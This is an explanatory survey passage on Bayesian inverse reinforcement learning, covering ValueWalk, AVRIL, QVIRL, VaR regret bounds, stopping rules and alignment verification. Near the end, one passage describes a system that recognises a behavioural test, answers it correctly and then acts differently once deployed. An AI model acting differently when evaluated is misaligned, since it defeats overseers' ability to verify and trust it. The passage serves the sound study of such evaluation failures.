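Even the successful run did not recover the rewards well. With all weight vectors scaled to length 1, the true reward weights were on average 1.355 from the nearest recovered ones, close to the 1.414 between vectors at right angles, which have nothing in common. Splitting a 100-round run across eight processors made the sampler 4.8 times as fast but cut the sorting score from 0.80 to 0.14, because the step that merged the results counted slightly different copies of one group as separate groups.

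### ValueWalk: sampling Q-values

Finding Q-values from rewards requires planning, but finding rewards from Q-values takes one line. Rearranging the definition of the Q-value gives the inverse Bellman equation:

R(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − γ · E[max over a′ of Q\*(s′, a′)]

In the two-room example, staying in the lounge has a Q-value of 10, which is the best Q-value in the lounge. The reward for staying is therefore 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1. Going from the study to the lounge has a Q-value of 9, so its reward is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0.

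Bajgar and colleagues (2024) introduced ValueWalk, which uses this equation to reverse the order of PolicyWalk's calculation. It proposes Q-values and puts them straight into the Boltzmann formula, then derives the reward from the equation and calculates that reward's prior probability. Because the prior is a density over rewards but the walk moves through Q-values, the calculation also includes a factor for how much the equation expands or shrinks volumes when it converts Q-values to rewards. Bajgar and colleagues found that omitting this factor made no significant difference in practice.

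The simpler calculation also makes it easy to find which direction of change in the reward raises its posterior probability. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a more efficient kind of MCMC, uses that direction to propose distant rewards that are still plausible. PolicyWalk's random jumps are either so large that the walk rejects most of them or so small that successive samples are nearly identical. Because similar samples add little information, Bajgar and colleagues measured how many seconds each method took to produce as much information as one independent sample. They also built a version of PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian proposals, to separate the effect of the proposals from that of the simpler calculation.

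| Method | Grid with 9 states | Grid with 36 states | Grid with 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian proposals | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, better proposals made PolicyWalk about 13 times as fast, and ValueWalk, which avoids planning, was another 24 times as fast. This extra speed did not seem to change the result, since statistical tests on the 9-state grid found no significant difference between the rewards that PolicyWalk and ValueWalk sampled.

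The reward posterior for the 9-state grid was also complicated. The demonstrator walked to a goal in the corner, where the task ended, and avoided a dangerous square next to it. The posterior allowed the goal to have a negative reward, but only if other squares had negative rewards too, since a person might go to the goal just to stop losing points. The distribution for the dangerous square was strongly skewed. A method that fits a separate bell curve to each reward can't represent this skew or the dependence between rewards.

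ValueWalk loses little accuracy on small grids with known dynamics, but it still needs many samples. For tasks with continuous states, it must replace the table of Q-values with a small neural network. In its main tests on these tasks, it also used the recorded next state instead of an average over possible next states. Training took 2 to 19 hours, while the faster method that Bajgar and colleagues used for comparison took 1 to 5 minutes.

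### AVRIL: one Q-function for many rewards

The faster method, AVRIL, comes from *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021). AVRIL uses variational inference, which adjusts the parameters of a family of simple distributions to find the one closest to the posterior. It describes each reward by a normal distribution, and a neural network outputs the mean and variance.

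Variational inference would normally draw rewards from the fitted distribution and check how well each explains the demonstrations. For IRL, that would bring back the planning problem. Chan and van der Schaar instead train a second network that represents a single Q-function, and they adjust both networks together to maximise the sum of three terms over the recorded steps:

log P(a | s, Q) − KL(q(R) ‖ p(R)) + λ · log q(Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′))

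The first term favours Q-functions that predict the person's actions. The second penalises moving the fitted reward distribution q away from the prior p. The third uses the inverse Bellman equation to compute the reward that the Q-function implies, and favours reward distributions that make this reward likely. The weight λ sets the strength of the third term.

The demonstrations enter only through the first term, which contains the Q-function but not the reward distribution. *X-KD* (2026) points out that this is inconsistent with the standard variational objective, in which the likelihood depends on the reward. Chan and van der Schaar themselves called the step "theoretically suspect", because one Q-function corresponds to one reward and cannot reflect a distribution over rewards.

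The spread shrinks because AVRIL has only one Q-function. If the dynamics are known, a Q-function determines the reward exactly, so all the uncertainty in the true posterior over rewards comes from uncertainty about the Q-function. In the two rooms, the original and shaped rewards have different Q-values that predict the same behaviour, but the original reward for staying in the lounge is 1 and the shaped reward is 0. A true posterior includes both possibilities, while AVRIL centres its distribution near the reward implied by its single Q-function.

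The remaining spread comes mostly from λ. Suppose the prior for some reward has a variance of 1 and the Q-function implies a reward equal to the prior mean. The objective then depends on the fitted variance v through two terms, ½(log v − v) from the penalty and −½λ log v from the constraint. Their sum is largest at v = 1 − λ, so the fitted distribution matches the prior at λ = 0 and shrinks to a point as λ approaches 1. When λ is above 1, the objective keeps rising as v falls towards zero. Recording the same step a hundred times multiplies both terms by a hundred and does not change the best v, so the variance does not measure the amount of evidence.

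Bajgar and colleagues (2026) observed this sensitivity on a 9-state grid, using AVRIL, which they had adapted to use the known dynamics. At λ = 0.1 the result was essentially the prior. At λ = 0.2 the standard deviation was below 0.2 in five states, where MCMC gave values between 40 and 64. At λ = 0.5 it was below 0.001 in eight states. The standard deviation collapsed before λ reached 1, perhaps because a single reward can have several constraint terms, one for each action in the state. With n constraint terms for each penalty term, the formula becomes v = 1 − nλ. Bajgar and colleagues note that the original AVRIL paper gives no guidance on choosing λ.

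AVRIL still imitates people well. Chan and van der Schaar tested it on hospital records of decisions about ventilators and antibiotics, where it predicted doctors' choices more accurately than the methods they compared it with. They also found, on a small grid, that its reward distribution was widest where there were no demonstrations, as it should be. But the original method updates rewards only at recorded steps, so an unvisited state keeps its prior even when a person's route around it is evidence about its reward. In the 2024 tests, AVRIL missed the dangerous square for this reason. Its predictions of actions also tended to become less certain as demonstrations were added, which suggests they were too confident at first.

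### QVIRL: a joint distribution over Q-values

QVIRL, which Bajgar and colleagues introduced in August 2026, combines AVRIL's speed with ValueWalk's focus on Q-values. Like AVRIL, it uses variational inference, but it fits a distribution over Q-values and derives the reward distribution from it. For each state and action, a network outputs a mean, a standard deviation and a short list of numbers called an embedding. Together, these outputs define a joint normal distribution over all the Q-values, in which state-action pairs with similar embeddings have strongly correlated Q-values.

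The correlations matter because demonstrations reveal differences between Q-values much better than their levels. Suppose an action's Q-value and the value of the next state each have a standard deviation of 10, and γ = 0.9. If the two were independent, the inverse Bellman equation would give the reward a standard deviation of √(10² + 9²), or about 13.5. If they were perfectly correlated, most of the uncertainty would cancel, leaving a standard deviation of 10 − 9 = 1. A method that ignored correlations could therefore badly misjudge the uncertainty in the reward, even with the right uncertainty for every Q-value.

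QVIRL needs several approximations to work quickly. The equation contains the maximum of several Q-values, and the maximum of normal variables is not itself normal. QVIRL approximates this maximum with a normal distribution, using a method from 1961 that takes two variables at a time. It uses another formula to approximate the average probability of each action over all the possible Q-values. It then takes the logarithm of that average, which penalises spread less than averaging the logarithms, as standard variational inference does. Its normal distributions also cannot represent lopsided posteriors. Any of these approximations could distort the reported uncertainty, so its accuracy has to be tested.

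### Testing the intervals

Interval coverage is a common test of whether a posterior is correct. A 90% interval for a reward is a range that contains 90% of its posterior probability. To check such intervals, a researcher draws a reward from the prior, simulates a person with that reward, runs the method on the simulated behaviour and records whether the interval contains the true reward. If the posterior is correct, the interval contains the true reward in 90% of repetitions.

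We can see why at the fork by simulating 3,000 people, 1,000 for each value of c, who each make one choice. About 47 of the people with c = 1 take the detour, as do 993 of those with c = 9 and nearly all of those with c = 20. Of the people who take the detour, 97.7% have c = 9 or c = 20, which is the posterior probability of those two values. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) develops a general version of this check, and *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) adjusts intervals that fail it.

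Bajgar and colleagues ran the test on 100 random 8-by-8 grids. The simulated person gave five demonstrations of five steps each, with β = 2. They used 5,000 ValueWalk samples for each grid as the reference posterior. They gave AVRIL an advantage by choosing the λ that brought it closest to the reference on ten other grids.

| Method | True reward inside the 90% interval | Demonstrator's action probability inside the 90% interval | Average distance from ValueWalk's reward distribution |
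|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | 91.0% | 0 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 91.3% | 0.49 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | 72.7% | 1.70 |

AVRIL's nominal 90% intervals missed the true reward almost half the time. The model of the person was correct and the prior was almost exactly right, so the computation caused this false certainty. QVIRL's intervals were about as accurate as ValueWalk's, and each run took 2 to 15 minutes on one processor core.

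A good coverage score is weaker evidence than a bad one, because a method can score well without learning anything. For example, the prior's 90% interval contains the true reward 90% of the time. Modrák and colleagues note that the usual form of their check cannot detect a method that ignores the data and returns the prior, and they recommend also checking quantities that depend on the data, such as the likelihood.

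This matters for the grid test, where 25 recorded steps could cover at most 25 of the 64 squares. Bajgar and colleagues also report the average log probability density at the true reward, where higher is better. ValueWalk scored −2.43, QVIRL −2.44 and AVRIL −7.57. The prior, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3, would score about −2.52 without any demonstrations. QVIRL therefore did better than the prior, but there was little to learn about the average square, and much of QVIRL's good coverage comes from squares where the right answer was close to the prior.

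The test also depends on simulated people who match the methods' assumptions. Their rewards came from the prior that the methods used, except that a rule turned the highest-reward squares into end points. The simulated people were Boltzmann-rational, and the methods were given their β. Modrák and colleagues write that such simulations cannot reveal a mismatch between the model and the process behind real data. The 90.1% therefore shows that QVIRL approximates a given posterior well, but not that a 90% interval would contain a real person's reward 90% of the time. In a separate experiment, Bajgar and colleagues gave QVIRL the wrong β, but they measured how well it predicted the best action rather than how often its intervals contained the true reward.

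### Tails, questions and larger tasks

Many uses of a posterior depend on its tails, which contain the unlikely rewards under which a policy could do badly. Bajgar and colleagues tested this on the same grids by choosing two policies, one that maximised the average return and one that maximised the average return over the worst 10% of rewards in the method's own posterior. They scored both policies against ValueWalk's posterior, with 0 for a random policy and 100 for the best policy under the true reward.

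With ValueWalk, planning for the worst 10% of cases raised the score in those cases from 59.9 to 62.1 and lowered the average score from 112.1 to 107.7. (Scores can exceed 100 because these rewards come from the posterior rather than the true grid.) With QVIRL, the average fell further, from 106.4 to 89.6, while the worst-case score only rose from 49.0 to 49.7, well within the margin of error. Coverage of individual rewards could not have revealed that QVIRL's cautious policy gives almost no protection, because a policy's return is the sum of many rewards and so depends on whether they are low together.

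AVRIL did much worse than QVIRL and ValueWalk. Under the true reward, the policy for AVRIL's average reward scored −22.2, below the random policy, while the corresponding policies for QVIRL and ValueWalk scored 70.8 and 75.4.

Uncertainty also determines which demonstrations a method requests. In a test that allowed up to 30 requests, QVIRL improved almost as fast as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stalled after about 10. Requests were chosen by how informative they were expected to be about the reward, which requires a distribution over Q-values. AVRIL does not provide one, so Bajgar and colleagues had to sample rewards from its posterior and solve the planning problem for each. They attribute the stall to uncertainty estimates that did not update enough. The formula for v may explain this, because if λ largely fixes the variance, new demonstrations do little to show which states need more demonstrations.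 In earlier work on active learning, Bajgar and colleagues (2025) had also found AVRIL's uncertainty estimates unreliable for choosing requests.

Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing task with eight continuous measurements, is too large for computing a trustworthy reference posterior. QVIRL reached expert-level performance there with fewer demonstrations than the other methods, although they all caught up by 15 demonstrations. It learned substantially faster when it chose where each demonstration started than when the starting points were random. These results show that QVIRL's uncertainty is useful for ranking requests for demonstrations, which is a weaker requirement than getting the size of the uncertainty right.

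QVIRL also learned to play two Atari games from raw screen images and 20 demonstrations each. It averaged 19.7 points in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, compared with 20.0 and 740 for IQ-Learn, a strong method that learns only one Q-function. QVIRL gave much higher probability to the expert's actions in unseen demonstrations. Its average log-likelihoods were −2.09 and −5.19, against −12.43 and −8.99 for IQ-Learn. Both games normally have six actions, so guessing uniformly would score −1.79 per action. If the reported figures are averages per action, QVIRL scored below this and was still overconfident, though far less so than IQ-Learn.

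There is another reason the good coverage on grids may not carry over to these larger tasks. On a grid, QVIRL can compare its reward distribution with the prior everywhere, and Bayes' rule fixes the balance between the prior and the demonstrations. In a continuous task, it can compare them only at sampled points, and the designer has to choose a weight for the comparison. Bajgar and colleagues describe QVIRL as robust to this weight, but without a reference posterior they could not check whether the intervals were too narrow.

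### Cheaper substitutes

An ensemble is the simplest substitute for a posterior. A researcher trains several reward networks from different random starting points and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), which covers reward models for language models, lists ensembles as a practical option but warns that the variance is useful only if it tracks the true uncertainty. The procedure doesn't force the networks to cover all the rewards that fit the demonstrations. Networks that share the same data and training method can all settle on the same reward even when others fit equally well, in which case their agreement reflects how they were trained.

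*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) presents Bayesian REX, which avoids planning by using demonstrations that someone has ranked from worse to better. The probability that a person prefers one recorded sequence to another depends only on the total reward of each, which is easy to add up. A neural network first learns to summarise each game screen as 64 numbers. The method then freezes the network and treats the reward as a weighted sum of these numbers, so MCMC only samples the weights. Bayesian REX produced 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop, while standard Bayesian IRL would need more than ten hours of training on a graphics processor for a single sample.

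The speed depends on having rankings. When Brown and colleagues had only optimal demonstrations, they generated rankings by assuming that each demonstration was better than random behaviour. With more than five demonstrations, this did significantly worse than standard Bayesian IRL on small grids. The posterior also covers only the weights, so if the frozen network omits something the person cares about, no set of weights can restore it. More rankings can then make the weights look more certain without revealing the omission.

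## From uncertainty about the reward to a bound on regret and a rule for stopping

After one observed detour at fork A, 1.14 bits of uncertainty about the cost of the mud remain. This uncertainty hardly matters to an apprentice that only has to choose a route at that fork, because the detour is the wrong choice only if c = 1, which has a probability of 0.023.

Suppose the apprentice then reaches a second fork, B, with the same mud but a detour that costs 12. The posterior has not changed, but it now gives each route an almost equal probability of being better. Entropy depends only on how probable each reward is, while the risk to the apprentice also depends on how much it would lose under each one.

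| Policy | Regret if c = 1 | Regret if c = 9 | Regret if c = 20 | Expected regret | 95% VaR | 95% conditional VaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour at A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Cross at A | 0 | 5 | 16 | 10.3 | 16 | 16 |
| Detour at B | 11 | 3 | 0 | 1.7 | 3 | 6.7 |
| Cross at B | 0 | 0 | 8 | 3.9 | 8 | 8 |

### Value-at-risk

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the posterior to bound how badly a policy might do. Their measure of regret is the expected value difference (EVD):

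EVD(π, R) = V\*(R) − V^π(R)

The expected value difference (EVD) is the policy's regret under reward R, averaged over the states in which the task can start. Each reward in the posterior gives one EVD, so the posterior gives a distribution over regret. The value-at-risk (VaR) at level α is the smallest number z such that the regret is at most z with probability at least α.

To find the 95% VaR at the forks, we list the possible regrets from smallest to largest and add their probabilities until the total reaches 0.95. For the detour at A, a regret of zero has probability 0.487 + 0.490 = 0.977, so the VaR is 0. For the detour at B, a regret of zero has probability 0.490, and including a regret of 3 brings the total to 0.977, so the VaR is 3. For crossing at B, a regret of zero has probability 0.510 and the only other possible regret is 8, so the VaR is 8.

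VaR does not depend on how large the regret is beyond the chosen level. If c = 1, the detour at B has a regret of 11, but the 95% VaR would still be 3 if that regret were 11,000. At the 98% level, the VaR is 11. Conditional VaR, which Brown and Niekum mention as an alternative, is the average regret over the worst 5% of the probability. For the detour at B, this average is 6.7, because the 5% consists of 0.023 with a regret of 11 and 0.027 with a regret of 3. The cautious policies in the tests of QVIRL were based on a similar average, taken over returns instead of regret.

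A stricter approach would bound the regret under every possible reward, but this gives weight to rewards that the demonstrations make very unlikely. Brown and Niekum compared the two approaches in a driving simulator, using one 100-step demonstration in which the car changed lanes at random and avoided collisions. They ranked three policies. The first also avoided collisions but preferred the right-hand lane. The second stayed on the road but ignored other cars, and averaged 13.65 collisions. The third tried to hit other cars and averaged 42.75. The 95% VaR bounds were 0.85, 1.09 and 2.44, which ranked the policies correctly. The worst-case bounds were 5.51, 1.93 and 4.11, which ranked the first policy last because its choice of lanes differed most from the demonstration and the worst case includes rewards that depend only on lanes.

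VaR bounds also need far less data than older guarantees. Brown and Niekum compared them with a 2008 bound by Syed and Schapire on 200 random 9-by-9 grids. With one demonstration, the average 95% VaR bound was 0.94 and the older bound was 143. With nine demonstrations, they were 0.13 and 48. The older method would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to match the VaR bound from one demonstration. The 95% VaR bound was at least as large as the true regret in 98% of cases.

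However, the two numbers are different kinds of guarantees. Syed and Schapire's bound does not use a posterior, so it does not depend on a prior or on a formula for the person's mistakes. The VaR bound is tighter because it relies on more assumptions, and those assumptions were right in this test, where the grids' rewards were random, the prior was uniform and the simulated person always acted optimally.

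### Putting regret on a common scale

A regret of 3 means little by itself, because the behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational person does not reveal the scale of their rewards. Brown and Niekum fixed the scale by requiring the sizes of the reward weights to add up to 1. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead divide by the regret of a policy that picks actions uniformly at random:

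nEVD(π, R) = (V\*(R) − V^π(R)) / (V\*(R) − V^rand(R))

This normalised expected value difference is 0 for the best policy, 1 for a policy that does as well as random and more than 1 for a policy worse than random. Multiplying the reward by a positive number scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the ratio stays the same. Potential shaping doesn't change it either, because it shifts every policy's value from a given starting state by the same amount, which cancels. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) used an earlier stopping criterion that divided by V\* alone, which gives a negative number when all the rewards are negative, as they are at the forks.

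Normalising has its own drawback, because it hides the size of a loss. At a fork with two routes, a random policy loses half the difference between them on average, so always taking the wrong route scores 2 whatever the value of c. The detour at B is wrong with probability 0.510 and crossing is wrong with probability 0.490, so both have a normalised 95% VaR of 2. The scores no longer distinguish losing 3 from losing 8, because the formula divides each loss by the amount at stake under the same reward. A user who cares about the size of the loss and trusts the assumed β would learn more from the version without normalisation.

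### Deciding when to stop

Trinh and colleagues use the bound to let a robot decide when it has seen enough demonstrations. The user sets a threshold ε for the regret and a level α, and the demonstrations are sufficient when the regret is at most ε with posterior probability at least α. After each demonstration, the robot goes through these steps:

1. Update the posterior and draw N rewards from it by MCMC.
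2. Find the most probable reward and compute the best policy for it. This is the robot's current policy.
3. For each of the N rewards, compute the normalised regret of the current policy.
4. Sort the N regrets from smallest to largest and take the one in position j.
5. Stop if this regret is at most ε. Otherwise, ask for another demonstration.

The simplest choice for 100 samples and α = 0.95 would be the 95th regret in the list. But a sample can contain too few of the rewards under which the policy does badly, and the 95th regret would then be too small. With independent samples from a continuous distribution, this happens about 62% of the time. To be 95% confident of not underestimating the VaR, the robot has to go further up the list. Trinh and colleagues calculate the position as

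j = ⌈Nα + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½⌉

where z = 1.645 for 95% confidence and the brackets mean rounding up. With N = 100, Nα is 95 and the square root is √4.75, or 2.18. The sum is 95 + 3.59 − 0.5 = 98.09, so the robot uses the 99th regret.

Each sampled regret has a 95% chance of being below the true VaR. The 99th smallest of 100 samples is below the VaR only if at least 99 of them are, which has a probability of 3.7%. A second formula in the paper, if applied literally, gives the 98th smallest, which would be too small 11.8% of the time. With fewer than 59 samples, even the largest sampled regret would not give 95% confidence.

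If the robot has to choose only at fork A, it should be able to stop after one detour, because the exact VaR is 0. With 100 samples, however, the 99th regret is above zero whenever at least two of the sampled rewards have c = 1. This happens about two-thirds of the time, so the robot usually asks for a second demonstration. After a second detour, c = 1 is so improbable that the robot almost always stops. With 1,000 samples, the robot uses the 961st regret and would almost always stop after the first detour, so more computation can save the person a second demonstration.

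At fork B, more computation would not help. The most probable cost is c = 20, so the robot plans to take the detour, but about half of the sampled rewards have c = 9, which makes the detour the wrong choice. If the robot can only watch the person at A, it would need to see about 450 detours in a row before the 95% VaR fell to zero.

This rule uses the figure of 95% in two different ways. The level α concerns which reward is true, and only new evidence about the person can change the VaR at that level. The other 95% concerns sampling error and applies to a single check, but the robot checks again after every demonstration. If the VaR stays just above the threshold for 20 checks, the chance that at least one of them underestimates it is about 53%. The calculation also assumes that the samples are independent, although successive MCMC samples are often similar. If the MCMC walk missed a group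 of plausible rewards altogether, the regret in position 99 would be low, with nothing to indicate the error. Large, well-mixed samples reduce both problems.

The choice of policy matters less because the bound applies to any policy. If the best policy for the most probable reward is a poor one, the bound will usually be high, and the learner will then request more demonstrations.

### How well the rule worked

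Trinh and colleagues first checked the bounds in 5-by-5 gridworlds with four kinds of square, at levels of 90%, 95% and 99%. The bounds were high after one or two demonstrations, but after five or six they were close to zero, and so were the amounts by which they exceeded the true regret. At all three levels, the bound was at least as large as the true regret in almost every gridworld.

They then tested the stopping rule in four simulated domains: gridworlds, driving on a looped road, landing a spacecraft, and guiding a robot arm past a pit of lava. In the first two, each demonstration was the best action in a randomly chosen state. In the other two, which have continuous states, each demonstration was a whole optimal path. Looser thresholds let the robot stop after fewer demonstrations, and the bound remained above the true regret in a large majority of runs at every threshold. In one set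 of runs on two discrete environments, the proportion of correct bounds and the proportion of optimal actions in the learned policy never fell below 95%.

They tried a second definition of sufficiency, for users who already have a safe but mediocre policy. The robot stops when it is confident that its policy beats the existing one by a set percentage. This version was more cautious and often failed to declare success when the robot's policy was already good enough, especially when the user demanded an improvement close to 100%.

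For comparison, Trinh and colleagues adapted two simpler stopping rules from ordinary machine learning. Under the convergence rule, the robot stops when its policy has stayed the same for a set number of demonstrations. Under the validation rule, it sets aside some demonstrations and stops when its policy matches all of them. The convergence rule needed few demonstrations, but its accuracy was low and varied a lot. The validation rule was also inaccurate and needed very many demonstrations, particularly in the continuous domains, where an exact match is hard to achieve.

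Some of the gap in accuracy comes from how they scored the rules. In one version of the experiment, they counted a run of the convergence rule as accurate only if the final policy was optimal everywhere, whereas a run of the VaR rule was accurate if its bound was correct. The F1 score gives a fairer comparison, because it applies the same test to every rule:

F1 = TP / (TP + ½(FP + FN))

A true positive (TP) is a declaration of sufficiency when the regret is at most ε, and a false positive (FP) is a declaration when the regret is above ε. A false negative (FN) is a failure to declare sufficiency when the regret is already at most ε. The score weights the two errors equally, so a rule with 80 true positives and 20 false positives scores 0.89, the same as a rule with 80 true positives and 20 false negatives. However, the first rule would have led to the release of 20 bad policies, while the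 second would only have led to some unnecessary demonstrations. Anyone choosing a rule for a robot that could hurt someone therefore needs the two counts separately.

The forks show why the simpler rules can stop too early. Suppose a robot will have to choose at B, but the person demonstrates only at A and takes the detour every time. From the first detour onwards, c = 20 is the most probable cost and the robot's policy is to take the detour at both forks. If the convergence rule requires three demonstrations without a change, the robot stops after four. There is then a 49% probability that c = 9, in which case its policy at B is wrong. The validation rule does no better, since every detour the robot sets aside matches its policy.

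Both rules treat repeated evidence as if it were new. A policy can stay the same because the demonstrations have shown which policy is best or because they are irrelevant to that question. The VaR rule tells these cases apart by checking the policy against the other rewards that still fit the demonstrations. Trinh and colleagues tested this by giving the robot either informative demonstrations or ambiguous ones, which repeated earlier demonstrations or fitted many possible tasks. With a regret threshold of 0.5, the robot asked for more demonstrations when they were ambiguous.

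In a user study, people taught the robot in six rounds, one for each combination of three stopping methods and two environments, without knowing which method was in use. They gave one action at a time through a website until the robot signaled that it needed no more. They then viewed the learned policy and rated from 1 to 5 how well it matched what they intended. Trinh and colleagues report that their approach let robots reach the performance users wanted without requiring too many demonstrations or perfect ones.

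The participants had an unusually clear idea of their own reward functions. In the gridworld, the researchers showed them the reward for each kind of square. In the driving task, the participants wrote down weights for the lanes, collisions and dirt beforehand. The researchers could therefore calculate the true regret, but most people who teach a robot would not start with a list of numbers. The study tested the mistakes people make in carrying out a known reward, but not the harder case of a person whose preferences do not fit the robot's features.

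### Testing a robot that has already learned

A stopping rule relies on the robot's assessment of itself, but a person may also want to test a finished robot without knowing how it learned. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) compares such a test to a driving test, because it is a short set of questions that any robot can take. The paper calls a policy ε-value aligned if its regret under the person's reward is at most ε in every state. This is stricter than a limit on the EVD, which averages over starting states and so can be small even when the loss in a rare starting state is large.

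The tester sets a maximum false positive rate, which is the probability that a robot with regret above ε passes, and a maximum false negative rate, which is the probability that an acceptable robot fails. The aim is to find the smallest set of questions that keeps both rates within these limits.

Such a test can be short because it does not have to determine the robot's reward. Suppose a tester for whom c = 9 wants to check a robot that will choose at forks A and B. The tester needs to know only whether the robot prefers the detour at A and the mud at B. Any robot that agrees with the tester about the detours and has a c between 4 and 12 will pass the test and choose correctly at both forks.

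The questions must establish strict preferences. Otherwise a robot whose reward makes every policy optimal could pass and then do anything. Brown and colleagues therefore require the robot's reward to make each of the tester's best actions strictly better than every action that is not among them. If the reward is a weighted sum of k features, each requirement is a linear inequality in the weights. The tester can remove redundant inequalities with a standard optimisation method.

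The proof that such a test never passes a bad robot assumes that the robot is rational, meaning that it acts optimally for some reward function, and that it shares the features in which the tester's reward is written. If the robot can report its weights, one question is enough. If it can report only the rewards of individual states, the tester needs at most k questions. If it can only compare sequences of behaviour, the number of random comparisons needed for an accurate test grows logarithmically. In a small grid with an island, water and a goal, two comparisons were enough, one between reaching the goal and wandering on land, and one between land and water.

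Without the assumption of rationality, no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment. A robot that chooses the wrong route 1% of the time would have a 37% chance of passing 100 questions about the same fork. Brown and colleagues designed three practical tests that check only which action the robot would take. One uses states where the best action is much better than the average one, and the other two use states or paths chosen to reveal the most about the reward. A perfectly aligned robot should always pass all three, but on random grids each test also passed some misaligned robots. The tests that used weights or comparisons made no errors on those grids.

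The tester may not be able to write down a reward function either. In that case, an algorithm can ask a person to compare pairs of driving sequences, infer a posterior over reward weights and turn the informative comparisons into a test. It drops a comparison if the two sequences' estimated values differ by less than ε, since an acceptable robot might prefer either one. These estimates use the posterior mean, so any error in the inferred reward carries over into the test.

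With a simulated person, the best tests were 100% accurate, and one of them needed only six of the 100 comparisons the person had answered. A robot's reward counted as aligned if it agreed with the true one on a much longer list of similar questions, so this accuracy only measures how well a short test predicts the result of a long one. In a pilot study with real human answers, accuracy reached 72%. The researchers answered the questions themselves and judged alignment by looking at one driving sequence for each reward, a procedure they describe as "unjustified". The 72% was also the best result across several values of ε, on a set of rewards chosen to be roughly half aligned, where guessing would score about 50%. Raising ε removed questions that aligned robots were failing, but raising it beyond about 1 allowed more additional misaligned robots than aligned ones to pass.

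### One environment and one model

Every bound and test described so far holds only for the environment and model it was built with. The robot with c = 5 passes the tester's questions about forks A and B, but at a third fork, where the detour reduces the reward by 7, it would cross the mud and the tester would lose 2. Similarly, the apprentice's 95% VaR of 0 at A does not apply to B.

The posterior does carry over, so an apprentice that knows how the new environment works can recalculate the regret with the same sampled rewards. Suppose the posterior for the two-room example gives equal probability to the original reward and the shaped one. While the door works, the same policy is best under both, so its VaR is zero at every level and the robot would stop asking for demonstrations. Once the door jams, the 95% VaR is 71 for staying in the lounge and 10 for leaving to try the door. The robot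 would miss this increase if it relied on the old bound instead of recalculating.

If the robot does not know how the new environment works, it cannot recalculate. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies a robot that imitates an expert and may halt when it cannot act reliably. The robot has labelled demonstrations from the old environment and recordings of the states that the same expert visits in the new one. The algorithm is designed to halt rarely in the old environment and to keep regret low before it halts in the new one. It trades a guarantee that the robot will finish the task for one that holds however the consequences of actions change.

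Brown and colleagues prove that a tester can verify a robot across all environments with the same states and reward by testing it in only two specially built ones. They rescale the reward so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. In every other state, the robot chooses between staying and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state, as in Amin and Singh's work. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the permitted error in each reward is ε(1 − γ)/2, or 0.05. For a state worth 0.6 to the tester, the gamble's chance of reaching the best state is therefore 0.55 in the first environment and 0.65 in the second. The robot passes if it stays in the first and gambles in the second, which shows that it values the state at between 0.55 and 0.65. The tester needs complete control over the consequences of actions and has to see the robot's whole policy in both environments. The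 proof also divides by the difference between the robot's best and worst rewards, so it does not cover a robot that values every state equally, which could pass by chance.

Changes to the model of the person or the robot are harder to allow for. Brown and Niekum found that their bounds were often too low when they treated a demonstrator who made frequent mistakes as nearly perfect. Verification assumes that the robot has one fixed reward and answers according to it. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that passing a finite behavioural test does not uniquely identify a system as aligned if the system adapts to being evaluated. A robot that recognised the questions about forks A and B as a test could answer both correctly and then choose differently on the road.

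## Choosing which demonstration to ask for

At fork A, it would take about 450 detours in a row to distinguish c = 9 from c = 20. A single choice at fork B, where the detour costs 12, would nearly be enough, because a person with c = 9 crosses the mud there 95% of the time and a person with c = 20 almost never does. With active learning, the robot can choose where the person demonstrates, so it can ask for a demonstration at fork B. Bajgar and colleagues argue that this is useful because demonstrators' time is scarce and because the risky situations in which a robot most needs guidance may be rare in ordinary recordings.

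Nearly all the methods follow the same loop:

1. Compute the posterior over rewards from the demonstrations so far.
2. Give every possible starting state a score.
3. Ask the person to demonstrate from the state with the best score.
4. Add the answer to the record and go back to step 1.

The acquisition function is the rule that scores each possible question. The answer can be a single action or a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions. Scoring usually takes little computation. In the gridworld experiments of Bajgar and colleagues, nearly all the time went on recomputing the posterior, which took between 5 seconds and 5 minutes per round. The methods differ mainly in what they score, and some scores make the robot keep asking the same useless question indefinitely.

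### Where the candidate rewards disagree

The first method of this kind came from Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It asks where the candidate rewards disagree most about what the person would do. For each reward sampled from the posterior, the robot works out the probability of each action a in state s. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into K equal bins and finds μₖ(s, a), the share of the samples that fall in bin k. The score is the entropy of these shares, averaged over the actions:

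H̄(s) = −(1/|A|) Σₐ Σₖ μₖ(s, a) log₂ μₖ(s, a)

At fork B, with ten bins, the chance of a detour falls in the lowest bin for c = 1 and c = 9 and in the highest bin for c = 20. These two bins hold 51.0% and 49.0% of the probability, so the score is almost exactly 1 bit. At fork A, the highest bin holds 97.7% of the probability and the score is 0.16 bits, so the robot asks for a demonstration at B.

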